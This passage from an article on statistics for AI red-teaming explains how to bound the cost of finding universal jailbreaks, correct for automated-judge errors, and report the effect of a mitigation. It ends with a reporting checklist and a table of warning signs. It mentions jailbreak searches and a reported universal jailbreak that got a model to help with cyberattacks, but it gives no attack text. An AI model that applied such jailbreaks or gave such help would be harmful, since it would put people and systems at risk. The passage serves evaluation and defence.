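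Cost is a useful measure for deciding whether a system is hard enough to break. Showing that a mitigation made the system harder to break also requires a search on the same system without the mitigation. The leaderboard compares complete systems, so it can't show which of a developer's safeguards made the difference. For example, Claude Fable 5's filters rejected every plain request in the study before the model generated anything, so those results describe the filters and not how the model would have responded without them.

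### What "over $14,200" means

The bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol uses the same reasoning as the upper limit for a test with no successes. A search that finds three universal jailbreaks on average would find none about 5% of the time, so with 95% confidence, the average cost of finding one is at least a third of the cost of this search.

The bound applies to the average amount an attacker would have to spend, although Timm and colleagues present it as the minimum. A lucky attacker could spend less. If the true average were exactly $14,200 and attackers tried combinations in random order, about 7% would succeed within the first $1,000 and 63% before spending $14,200.

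The result is also consistent with there being many working jailbreaks. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations suggests that fewer than 0.3% of all possible combinations are universal. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could work. The 500 expert combinations provide further evidence against there being that many, since the same 500 included hundreds of universal jailbreaks for each of the other two models, which also shows that the attacks can work.

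The amount is only approximate. The same $14,200 appears for all 12 pairs of model and domain in which the random search found nothing, including biology on the two weaker models, so it doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally strong. It is also the same for an attacker who skips the cheap screening, although under the paper's formula that attacker's bound should be about 13 times as high.

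The search covered only attacks written in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack to the target's responses. These methods require more resources but can work better on strong systems. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks. This is compatible with the leaderboard's result, because the bound applies only to the kind of search FAR.AI ran.

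Judge errors add more uncertainty. People labelled 400 responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and an earlier Grok model. The automated judge had flagged 194 of these as successes, and 188 of those were real successes, as were 58 of the 206 it hadn't flagged. The judge therefore missed 24% of the real successes in this sample, but that figure depends on about half the responses having been flagged. If the judge flagged only 20% of responses in a full test, and the same shares of flagged and unflagged responses were real successes, it would miss about 54%. Those shares don't depend on how many responses are flagged, so any correction should use them.

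For the stronger systems, the researchers labelled 100 random responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, predecessors of the models in the table, and found no real successes after a second review. The judge's miss rate on these models is unknown because the samples contained no successes it could have missed. However, the labels suggest, without relying on the judge, that fewer than about 1.5% of the responses were real successes.

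### What to publish

A report on a mitigation should give readers enough to repeat the calculation and to disagree with it.

1. The systems. List the model version, test dates, system instructions, reasoning setting and every safeguard that was on or off. Timm and colleagues list the reasoning level for each model, including the two that ran at a lower level in the first stage.

2. The attacks. Explain where they came from, which system the attackers developed them on, how much time they had, and how many attacks the testers discarded. Say whether they discarded them before or after seeing results.

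3. The counts on both systems. Give successes and requests, for example "6 of 20", for each attack type as well as in total. Report the number of harmless requests that each system refused.

4. The attempts. State the attempt budget, the number of turns in a conversation and the rule for stopping. If testers looked at the results before the planned end, say so.

5. The judge. Publish the success criterion and the judge's errors on each system as counts. Explain how people chose the responses to label.

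6. The interval. Give one for the reduction as well as for each rate, name the method, and state whether the claim covers only the tested requests or a wider population.

7. The prior. If the analysis is Bayesian, state the prior and repeat the calculation with one that a sceptic would accept.

8. The tipping point. Give the baseline rate at which each claim fails and explain what would have to be true for the baseline to be that low.

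9. The raw outcomes. Publish a table with one row per attempt, showing the request's identification number, harm category, attack type, system, attempt number, judge's verdict and any human label.

The table of raw outcomes can leave out the text of the attacks and responses. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and offers the full version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. Gray Swan publishes its tracker's results under a licence that lets anyone examine and cite them. Reporting the outcome of each request is especially useful because other analysts can then recalculate the interval, group similar requests or leave out an attack type.

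### A model report of the invented case

In the invented case, suppose that the mitigation is an extra round of refusal training and that separate sets of labelled responses are available for checking the judge. The testers could report the result like this:

> Testers attacked the same model before and after an extra round of refusal training, with all other settings unchanged. They drew harmful requests at random from one pool and made one jailbreak attempt on each, using attacks developed on the earlier version. The judge counted 6 successes in 20 attempts before the training (30%; 95% Wilson interval 15% to 52%) and 20 in 200 after it (10%; 7% to 15%), a reduction of 20 percentage points (95% hybrid score interval 4 to 42). When tested on 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures from each version, the judge counted 90% of the successes and 8% of the failures as successes. Correcting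 for these errors gives rates of 27% and 2.4%, and a reduction of 24 points (95% normal interval −2 to 51). Without the correction, the probability that the training lowered the rate is 99% with uniform priors and 94% with a sceptical Beta(2, 18) prior for the baseline. The probability that it at least halved the rate is 85% with the uniform priors and 45% with the sceptical prior. If the rate after training is 10%, the training at least halved it only if the baseline was 20% or higher, and a 20% baseline corresponds to 4 successes in 20 instead of 6. The training probably made these attacks less successful, but the test does not establish by how much. Attackers who adapt to the new version may succeed more often. A separate file lists every outcome.

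If there is room for only one sentence, the testers could write: "Jailbreaks succeeded on 6 of 20 requests before the training and 20 of 200 after it, so the training probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain." Unlike "the training cut jailbreaks by 67%", this lets readers see how small the baseline test was.

### Warning signs

A block rate can sound precise but leave out the information readers most need. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". To support that claim with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 attempts with no successes. Even then, the figure would cover only one known technique, and an attacker might get past the classifier with a variation on it. Readers would also need to know how often the technique worked before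 the classifier was added, and whether the classifier blocks harmless requests that resemble it.

Disagreements about what counts as a jailbreak are another warning sign. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Such disputes are easier to settle if the developer published a success criterion before the test. If the developer publishes it only afterwards, readers can't tell whether it was chosen to exclude the result.

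| Warning sign | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| A percentage reduction without counts | How many requests succeeded, out of how many, on each system? |
| A comparison with an earlier model | What is the new model's rate with only this mitigation switched off? |
| A "baseline" with no definition | Does it mean no mitigation, no attack or existing tools? |
| A success rate without an attempt budget | How many tries did the attacker get on each request, and was the number the same on both systems? |
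| A very low rate on a fixed set of attacks | Did anyone develop new attacks on the mitigated system after the last fix? |
| "No jailbreak found" | Could the same team break the system with the mitigation off, and how long did they try with it on? |
| "As robust as the previous version" | How large an increase in the success rate could the test have missed? |
| One accuracy figure for the judge | How often was the judge wrong on each system, and how did people choose the responses they labelled? |
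| A reduction close to 100% | How many harmless requests does the system now refuse, and what is the upper limit of the mitigated rate? |
| A baseline from another paper | Did that test use the same model version, requests, judge and attempt budget? |
| A high probability that the mitigation "works" | Does "works" mean any reduction or a useful one, and what happens under a sceptical prior? |
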